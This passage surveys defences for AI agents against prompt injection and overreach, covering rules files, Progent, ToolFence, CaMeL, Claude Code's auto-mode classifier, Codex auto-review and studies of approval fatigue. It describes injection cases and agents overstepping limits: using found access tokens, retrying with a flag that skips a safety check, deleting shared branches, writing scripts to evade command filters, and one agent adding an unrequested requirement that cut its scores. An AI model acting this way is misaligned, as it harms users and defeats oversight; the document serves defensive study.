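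Those failure rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because all three models are small or old by late-2026 standards and Uppala's software forced them to call a tool on every request. In a separate test that let the models decline, 100 of the requests were impossible to satisfy with permitted tools. With only the written list, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call on 99% of those requests, and Qwen made none on 35%. The two tests used different requests, so their results aren't directly comparable, but forcing a call may account for much of Haiku's 11.5%.

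Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested four commercial and open coding agents on small software projects, with and without a 278-word file of rules in the project folder. The main measure was the number of bugs of eight kinds in the agents' code. Automatic checkers raised 31 flags, but Dhuri reviewed them without knowing which condition each came from and found that all were false alarms. All 56 matched pairs of runs therefore tied at zero bugs. Because the agents wrote none of these bugs even without the file, the study leaves open whether a rules file reduces bugs in harder work.

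Another part of the study gave three of the agents the opportunity to take forbidden actions, including calling a destructive admin route and following an instruction planted in the project's files. A gate, a filter with no model in it, blocked a fixed list of requests before they reached the service. Dhuri had planned to run the agents both with and without the gate, but an error in the run script left it on in every run that mattered for the comparison. The study therefore did not measure whether the rules file alone would have kept agents from taking these actions.

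Agents behind the gate tried to cross the boundary in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it, and the gate blocked them all. All five came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. In runs with no gate and a file of neutral text, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 cases. These counts are too small to determine the rules file's effect.

Two side results suggest that written rules can change what an agent does. Without the file, OpenCode found an access token in the project and used it in all five runs. With the file, which prohibited using any credential the agent had not been given, OpenCode tried to use a found token only once in five runs, and the gate blocked the request. Codex interpreted one line of the file more strictly than the other agents. It began requiring an extra identifier on requests where the task had not asked for one, and its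 score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points with the same file.

Uppala's results are better evidence than Dhuri's that written lists let through some calls they should block. Dhuri's gate blocked what was on its list, as expected, but Dhuri notes that it could do so only because each boundary was known in advance.

### Progent: rules over tools and arguments

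An office agent gets a new task with every request, so somebody has to rewrite lines 2 to 4 of its policy each time. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model draft the rules and ordinary code enforce them. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, using exact values, comparisons, lists or text patterns. When the agent makes a call, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks those that forbid before those that allow. If no rule applies, it refuses the call. After a refusal, Progent can end the run or ask the user, but by default it sends the model a message that explains the refusal and repeats the original task.

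The drafting model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. Some tasks can't be planned until the agent has read that text. In Progent's running example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. To carry out the list, the agent must summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, which takes three more tools. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The legitimate need for more tools and the attack both reach the agent as text in a tool result.

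Progent handles this by treating looser and tighter policies differently. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. If the drafting model proposes a new policy P′, Progent applies it automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true, looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. If it finds one, the change needs approval. Adding the three tools is such a change. Restricting Slack messages to the user's own account is not, so it takes effect at once. An injection that fools the drafting model into adding `send_email` can only produce a request for approval.

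In tests with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with injections in the tool results. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten other kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained task completion on both benchmarks, but they show this in charts without giving the numbers.

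For these tests they approved every proposed change automatically, to imitate a careless user. This made low rates harder to achieve, but it also meant the solver's check blocked nothing, so the low rates reflect how well GPT-4o wrote rules. The first policy alone, with no updates, brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, the rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

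*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that guarantees like Progent's depend on correct and complete rules, which people find hard to write, and that updates may loosen the limits when a tool result is hostile. The solver guards against loosened limits only if whoever approves the changes is careful. To help with the difficulty of writing rules, Progent lets an organisation write a few permanent rules that apply before the task's own. The company could write the rule about contracts once, and no drafting model could remove it. The permanent rules need care too, because a call that they explicitly allow skips the task's rules. If they allowed every `send_mail` call for convenience, line 3 of the office policy would have no effect.

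### ToolFence: permissions compiled from the request

ToolFence also has a language model write the policy, but it ties each sensitive argument to a source. Its compiler reads only the user's request and operator-reviewed tool descriptions. A malicious server can still give the agent misleading tool descriptions, but the compiler never reads them.

The compiler produces what Li and colleagues call capabilities. Each capability specifies a tool, the kind of effect it has, and how many times the agent may use it, and gives every argument one of three bindings. An attested argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record. A derived argument must match a named field in a named tool's output from the current session. A free argument can be anything. For the office task, the capability for `send_mail` would permit one use, with the manager's address attested against the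 staff directory and the subject and body left free.

Derived bindings matter when a task depends on outside information. If the user had asked the agent to reply to whichever supplier wrote about late deliveries, nobody could have listed the address beforehand. The capability could instead require that `to` match the sender field of an email that `read_mail` returned. An address in the body of an email would then fail the check, even though `read_mail` returned that address too.

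ToolFence checks calls with a guarded Petri net, a model in which tokens move between places and a step can happen only when the right tokens are present. The user's request creates permissions as tokens, and each use consumes one, so an attacker can't make the agent repeat a payment. Tool results go to a separate place, where they can supply the value for a derived argument but can't become permissions.

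A compiler that runs before the task begins will miss some steps. The agent may have to search a drive for the file it was asked to attach, or fetch a login code that a website has just emailed to the user. When a call has no matching capability, ToolFence sends it to a reviewer, a separate language model that can add a narrow permission for it. In tests on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, the agent completed 44.3% of tasks under attack with the full system, 40.1% with no defence, and 35.8% with ToolFence but no reviewer. Without the reviewer, the policy refused so much legitimate work that the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence.

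When Li and colleagues removed only the bindings from ToolFence in the same tests, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, while task completion under attack rose by less than one percentage point. Most of the additional successful attacks presumably used a permitted tool with an argument chosen by the attacker.

### CaMeL: following the data

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. It builds on a pattern of Simon Willison's with two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads emails and other outside text, but has no tools and can only return a value. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the office task, the program might be:

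```python
emails = read_mail()
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_mail(to=manager_address(),
          subject="Supplier emails this week",
          body=summary)
```

The privileged model writes the whole program before any email is opened. The supplier's injection reaches the quarantined model and may change the wording of the summary, but it cannot add a line to the program.

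That protects the choice of actions. To protect the arguments, the interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it, and passes the tags on to anything computed from that value. When the program calls a tool, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their tags. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email. The address stays tagged as untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the call.

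Tags can also show whether an email contains restricted information, which rules about addresses and attachments can't. If the interpreter tags a contract as readable only by company staff, any summary or email body derived from the contract carries the same tag. The policy can then block that email from leaving the company without checking whether its wording comes from a contract.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains a gap in this tracking while discussing criticism of CaMeL. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a deadline. If no email does, `urgent` keeps its trusted tag, even though its value depended on what the emails contained. An attacker could use such cases to pass a little information through a value tagged as trusted.

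CaMeL's fixed plan is a larger practical problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of its failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes a tool result showed that a further step was necessary, but the program didn't include it. In other cases a subagent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued without accounting for the difference. CaMeL also needs documentation of every tool's output format, because the privileged model has to write code for results it never sees.

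The protection can disappear when one agent instructs another, even if both run CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a main agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The main agent's program treated the summary as untrusted data, but put it in the message that told the notification agent what to do. The notification agent took this message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction as trusted and wrote a program that also sent the email. Their remedy gives each message between agents two parts, an instruction that can't contain tool results and a set of values that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read.

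### Security and task completion compared

The table shows how often attacks succeed and how often agents complete ordinary tasks when not under attack. For each measure, the first figure is without the defence and the second is with it.

| Design | Benchmark and model | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | little change (charts only) | Shi and colleagues |
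| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | little change (charts only) | Shi and colleagues |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | Li and colleagues |
| ToolFence | ASB, Qwen3-max | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | Li and colleagues |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 43.1% | Li and colleagues |
| CaMeL | ASB, Qwen3-max | 40.2% → 10.4% | 71.5% → 45.3% | Li and colleagues |
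| CaMeL, no data policies | MultiAgentDojo, average of five models | 12.9% → 0.2% | substantially lower | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL, no data policies | AssetOpsBench, average of five models | not measured | 21.6 points lower | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

MultiAgentDojo is a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, and AssetOpsBench consists of industrial maintenance tasks. Progent's results aren't directly comparable with the others, because the models, the attacks and the undefended agents' rates were different.

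Only Li and colleagues, who designed ToolFence, tested it side by side with CaMeL. In their tests, CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack but completed about a third fewer ordinary tasks than the undefended agent. It was also slower, averaging 81.7 seconds per AgentDojo run, compared with 10.3 for ToolFence and 6.3 with no defence. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's original evaluation more favourably, reporting that it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance.

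The choice of model probably explains some of this difference, since CaMeL depends on the privileged model's ability to write a program that anticipates what will happen. On AssetOpsBench, the loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, compared with an average of 21.6. But the strongest models also had the least to gain in security. Without any defence, GPT-5.5 resisted every MultiAgentDojo attack, and attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 1.5% of cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating these results as immunity, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in large public tests. An operator who expects such attackers has reason to accept some lost work. A 13-point loss is harder to justify for an agent that only drafts text for its user to read.

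### Clicks, commands and harm within the rules

All three designs assume that a call has a fixed meaning that rules can refer to, but a click does not. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues note in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen by having the privileged model plan for many possible situations in advance. The plans grew from about 5 tool calls to about 41, and roughly half of each plan was in branches that never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models without the defence.

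Even then, an attacker could influence which branch of the plan ran. Most plans included a step for closing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. The agent was following its plan, and a policy about clicks would not have distinguished the fake notice from a real one.

For web browsers, a partial solution is to check the HTTP requests sent to websites rather than the agent's clicks, as Christodorescu and colleagues do with their system ceLLMate. A request to delete a file is recognizable as one whatever clicks produced it. However, website developers have to explain what their requests mean, and Foerster and colleagues point out that desktop programs have no comparable layer to inspect.

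Shell commands are hard to judge for a similar reason. A rule can block any command that contains `curl`, a common program for transferring data, but the agent can write a Python script that opens the same connection, and the check would receive only a request to run a script. A sandbox works better here because it blocks the connection itself.

A policy that checks calls one at a time also can forbid an action but not require one. If the office agent never sends the summary, it breaks none of the five lines. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent must close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeL's privileged model writes a program, and their system, CaMeLoT, examines every path through it before it runs. If a path leaves a ticket open, the model gets that path as a counterexample and can repair the program. CaMeLoT has to simplify loops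 to examine every path, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

Some harmful calls satisfy every rule. The office policy lets the agent send its summary to the manager, and a supplier's injection could make the agent describe late deliveries as on time in that summary. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not address such attacks, and they left out two AgentDojo attacks that steered the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. They reasoned that an attacker who controls the hotel listings could simply change them, which would mislead a person too. That argument is fair for hotels but weaker for the supplier, who controls only one of the several emails that the summary should report accurately.

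ToolFence failed most often on AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads each attack over many records so that the harmful action looks like a necessary step in the task. With Qwen3-max, it reduced the attack success rate there from 76.3% to 29.4%, the lowest of any defence tested on that model. In some of the remaining cases, the reviewing model had approved a permission that was too broad. In a separate test of how narrowly ToolFence grants permissions, all five unauthorised calls that it allowed came from one banking task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. The check didn't block the payment because the account details came from the right source. A company can add a rule that holds every first payment to a new account for approval, which would catch this attack but also delay rent payments from users who really have moved.

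## Approval of actions by people and by classifiers

Line 4 of the office agent's policy requires someone to approve any email to a company address other than the manager's, because whoever wrote the policy could not know whether, say, the accounts department should get a copy of the summary. Coding agents need such case-by-case decisions far more often, since a shell command can do almost anything and whether it is welcome depends on what the user meant. Until early 2026, the user normally made these decisions, but now a second language model often does.

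### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| acceptEdits | Reading, editing files and common file commands |
| plan | Reading, and in some sessions commands that a classifier approves; edits wait until the user accepts a plan |
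| auto | Nearly everything, with a classifier reviewing the riskier actions |
| dontAsk | Only what the user approved in advance; the harness refuses the rest |
| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything, with no review |

Users can add standing rules to any mode. A deny rule blocks an action even in bypassPermissions, and an allow rule lets a command such as `npm test` run without a prompt in modes that would otherwise require one.

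According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. Some plans are surely rejected as a matter of taste, but the difference shows that users do object when they have something substantial to read.

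Most approval prompts give users very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that production systems mostly show the raw command on a single line, and that plans and previews of file changes are much more informative. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The paper found that inadequate user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. Of those 105, 80 involved users letting actions run without prompts, and 31 involved prompts that did not show what the command would do (a few involved both).

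Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to what one approves after too many requests. It also leads people to turn the requests off. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly as much freedom. Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule, so between about 24% and 48% of users had allowed arbitrary code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode.

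Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 70% of those who knew of an incident or a worrying practice often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. One possible reason is that people who approve carelessly have more incidents to know about. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

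### How auto mode decides

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*) as an alternative to bypassing permissions altogether. In August it became the default on most individual and team plans, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the default on every plan.

Claude Code first checks a proposed action against the user's rules, which can block it, trigger a prompt or let it run. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one for every command that begins with `python`, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force. Next, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control. It makes an exception for sensitive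 files such as its own settings. The classifier reviews the remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to most outside tools and attempts to start subagents.

The classifier is a language model with a long prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fixed template with three editable lists: what counts as trusted infrastructure, what to block, and which exceptions to allow. Most blocks don't apply if the user has asked for that exact action. In the examples from Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. A few hard blocks, such as the one on sending private data outside, apply whatever the user says.

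Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and what it calls overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve. The company keeps an internal log of such incidents. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague. An agent that hit a login error began searching configuration files for other access tokens, as the agent at PocketOS did. When a deployment failed its safety check, another agent retried with a flag that skipped the check.

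Auto mode has since stopped similar actions inside Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running containers) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control.

### What the classifier does not receive

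Claude Code removes the agent's own prose and the output of tools from the transcript before the classifier reads it. It removes the prose because an agent can write a persuasive argument that a deletion is safe or that the user already agreed to it, and Anthropic wanted the classifier to judge the action alone. It removes tool output because injected instructions arrive there. The classifier sees only the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups.

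In the office task, such a classifier would receive the request to summarise supplier emails for the manager, then a `send_mail` call that attaches a contract and goes to an outside address. It would not receive the supplier's paragraph, so the paragraph could not influence its decision. It wouldn't need the paragraph to judge the call, which clearly doesn't fit the request.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs, and found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier missed the fewest overeager actions when it saw only tool calls, but it also blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

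The drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where a value came from. If an agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic has since found other ways to give the classifier some of the missing facts. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. It also blocks a forced deletion of a folder whose name appears only in earlier output until the agent writes out the full name.

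A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them. If a result resembles a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context but doesn't remove the text.

Subagents need extra checks because a subagent treats the main agent's instruction as its user's request, as the notification agent did under CaMeL. The classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's original request. It then reviews the subagent's actions as they happen. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its whole history, in case something the subagent read hijacked it midway. If this last check finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the results.

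After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At launch, Anthropic ended runs with no user present at that point, but by September 2026, according to the documentation, the agent instead continued without the blocked action.

### False alarms and missed dangers

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers with a single token, block or allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Only if it blocks does the second stage run, with the same input and an instruction to reason before deciding. In March, Anthropic published the error rates with and without the second stage:

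| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release an action that the first stage flagged, but it never sees those that the first stage allowed. It can therefore only lower the number of false alarms and only raise the number of misses. Let m₁ be the share of dangerous actions that the first stage misses and m₂ the share of flagged dangerous actions that the second stage then releases. The overall miss rate is

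m = m₁ + (1 − m₁) · m₂.

With m₁ = 0.066 and m = 0.17, m₂ is about 0.11, meaning the second stage released about 11% of the overeager actions it reviewed. It also released about 95% of the harmless ones (all but 0.4 of every 8.5). It distinguishes the two well, but the overeager actions it released still more than doubled the misses.

The tradeoff makes sense for ordinary work. With only the first stage, an agent would run into about 85 false alarms per 1,000 calls, and users would soon go back to bypassing the checks. With both stages, it runs into about 4, and each usually requires one retry.

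The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" and reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push.

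### The study of 1,053 testers

For the August announcement, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

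Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone, and 110 would still have run. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, rather than 6. In this study, people were therefore no better at catching the commands the classifier missed than at catching the others, and possibly worse.

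Testers paid less attention as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

People probably did worse in this study than they would on work they cared about, because the test environment contained none of their own code and they had little to lose from a bad approval. The study also used only clearly dangerous commands, which suits a classifier with a written list of dangers, and included no doubtful cases where knowing the project would have helped a person. It doesn't measure how a careful engineer reviews a change to a live database.

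People did much better in a smaller experiment with a different design. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. In another group, a model let safe actions through and referred doubtful ones to the participant. That group blocked 53.9%, although the model had correctly referred all seven overreaching actions.

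Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, including any recipient or amount, and the decisions took about two minutes in total. More than a third of those actions deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of good ones. The 13.6% rate therefore shouldn't be taken as a general measure of human judgment. It describes tired people reading raw commands, as many users of coding agents do.

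### Real sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users were not randomly assigned to a mode. If people choose manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic advises, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The percentages also don't measure how common such harm is among sessions in general.

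Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier against them, and then retested the classifier on attacks that Apollo had held back. The new version caught about half of the held-back attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-back results are good evidence that the improvement extends to attacks Anthropic had not seen. Because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

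Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run injection tests on auto mode. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This is the most striking result but the least informative about the classifier, because even with all checks bypassed, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or about once in 1,100 attempts. The models were already resisting these attacks, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

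A reviewer could stop a larger share of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review. OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so the figures may no longer hold.

Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem, and this doubt was reasonable. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that was not among the 72 scenarios. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack worked in three or four of every five tries, depending on the version, and that each step looked reasonable by itself. A handful of tries can't establish a success rate, but they show again that a system that resists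 a fixed set of attacks can still be vulnerable to others.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026, but Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox without any review. The reviewer, a second agent, decides only when the first agent asks to do something outside the sandbox, such as contacting a blocked address or editing a file elsewhere on the machine. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the 7 refusals, the agent found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Under manual approval, the user would have had to decide on all 720 requests.

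The reviewer approves 99% of actions, a higher rate than Claude Code's users. Only tests with known dangers, not approval rates, can therefore distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of actions prompted by injections when the attacker wanted to run code, steal secrets or upload files. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to matter.

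Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up further facts, such as who owns job `abc123`. However, it may read the injected text that misled the agent. OpenAI accepts this risk to give the reviewer more context, whereas Anthropic limited what its classifier receives to avoid it.

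Repeated refusals also stop Codex, which ends the current turn after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer considers it again and can still refuse.

Actions inside the sandbox don't go to the reviewer, so an agent with write access to a folder can ruin everything in it without review. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request.

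### Unstated limits and hidden effects

Independent researchers got much worse results when they tested these reviewers on requests that left the limits of the task unstated. Soon after auto mode appeared, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 such requests, including some to clear out old build files without saying clearly which ones. Of the actions that went beyond the proper scope, 81.0% went ahead. More than a third of the actions that changed anything were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode does not send to the classifier. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file there. Even among the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones.

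*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., November 2026) tested the permission reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same requests. They approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively. Codex's reviewer also approved about 90% of the authorised actions, so its decisions barely depended on whether an action was authorised.

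It had little to go on. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made them wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. A user might ask for old files to be deleted and mean only their own, without saying so. When the researchers added one sentence stating the permitted scope, the reviewers' miss rates on the same recorded actions fell sharply, and they also blocked less legitimate work:

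| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The starting figures differ slightly from the first test because the reviewers judged the actions a second time. Stronger models did not help in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to reduce Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because it declined to answer any second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer.

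The added sentence helped the agents even more than it helped their reviewers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. However, the researchers took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will forget some limits and misstate others. Some errors also remained when the scope was stated clearly. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible.

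A reviewer may also know exactly what the user wants but not what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in one of the paper's two versions of the example, that file makes it erase the source code. The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in a copy of the workspace with no network access. It then gives a reviewing model a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

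In tests with harm hidden inside ordinary project tools, harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks under auto mode and 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier. Both setups used the same substitute models, GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so the 62.7% doesn't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. The comparison still shows how much the review improved when it included the actions' effects. Caper can't undo an email or a change on a remote server, so it has to cut off the network before it runs anything.

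### Human review of high-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully. The classifier's errors matter more for high-stakes changes, because one harmful deletion that it fails to block can outweigh months of saved clicks. The person responsible may also know things that nobody wrote down, such as which server a customer is using today. The tests with unstated limits suggest that such knowledge often determines whether an action is acceptable.

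Some of auto mode's most enthusiastic users already review certain actions themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all coding but reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set it not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. These examples come from Anthropic's own marketing, but the choices are sensible because sending a message or deleting a database may be impossible to undo.

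Fewer prompts did not produce stricter decisions in Yan's third group. Asking less often should leave people with more attention for each request, and the decline during the testers' sessions suggests that it does, but this group's results are a reason not to rely on that effect. These participants wrote standing rules before the agent started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then faced about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action. The comparison isn't quite even, because anyone who had chosen "never" received no prompt for those actions.

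The content of an approval prompt probably matters as much as its frequency. For line 4 of the office policy, a useful prompt would show the recipient, the full text and any attachments, and note that the user named only the manager in the request. The user could then spot an unwanted recipient without interpreting a tool call.

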